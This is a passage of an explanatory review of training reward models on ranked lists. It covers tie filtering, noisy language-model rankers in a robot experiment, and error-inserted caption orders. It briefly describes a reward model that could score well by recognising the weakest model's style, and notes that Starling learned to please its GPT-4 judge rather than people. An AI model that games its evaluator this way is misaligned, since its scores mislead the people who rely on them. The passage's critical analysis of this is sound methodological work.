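Near-ties are a practical problem with sorted scores. Haldar and colleagues had 3,854 complete lists, of which 444 contained an exact tie because the reward model worked with rounded numbers. They kept only the 2,279 lists in which neighbouring scores differed by at least 0.5. This filter removes orders that might be arbitrary, but it also removes the hardest comparisons from the training and test data.

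Haldar and colleagues deliberately used language models of different strengths to write the answers, and before filtering, the weakest model wrote the worst answer in 80 per cent of the lists. A reward model could therefore also do fairly well by recognising the weakest model's style, without learning much about what makes an answer good.

### Noisy rankers and constructed orders

Starling and the robot experiment used language models to rank answers or pictures directly. Such a ranker can order the same items differently when asked again, so its lists may contain noise, and that noise may not follow the softmax model. If the ranker misjudges the same kind of picture every time, longer lists will contain the same mistake. The robot results are compatible with this explanation, since the arm closed the door in only 54 per cent of tests when trained with the best list method, compared with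 100 per cent when trained on the simulator's true reward.

The choice of ranker may matter more than the choice of loss. In preliminary tests on a simpler task, reaching for a target, Katkuri and colleagues used a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, as the ranker, and the arm never succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna also struggled with complex scenes, so they had to try several tasks and camera positions before finding ones that worked.

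The order of Blume and colleagues' captions comes from the errors a language model inserts, not from a ranker, so it is correct as long as the model inserts them properly. This avoids disagreements about which of two captions is better, but the order doesn't show how serious each error is. A wrong colour and a wrong event each move a caption down one place, even if viewers would find one much worse.

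GPT-4 ranked the answers used to train Starling and also graded the finished chatbot, so a high score mainly shows that the chatbot learned GPT-4's preferences. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, the developers acknowledged that their system had learned to meet GPT-4's preferences. They expected that adding high-quality human responses would bring it closer to what people want.
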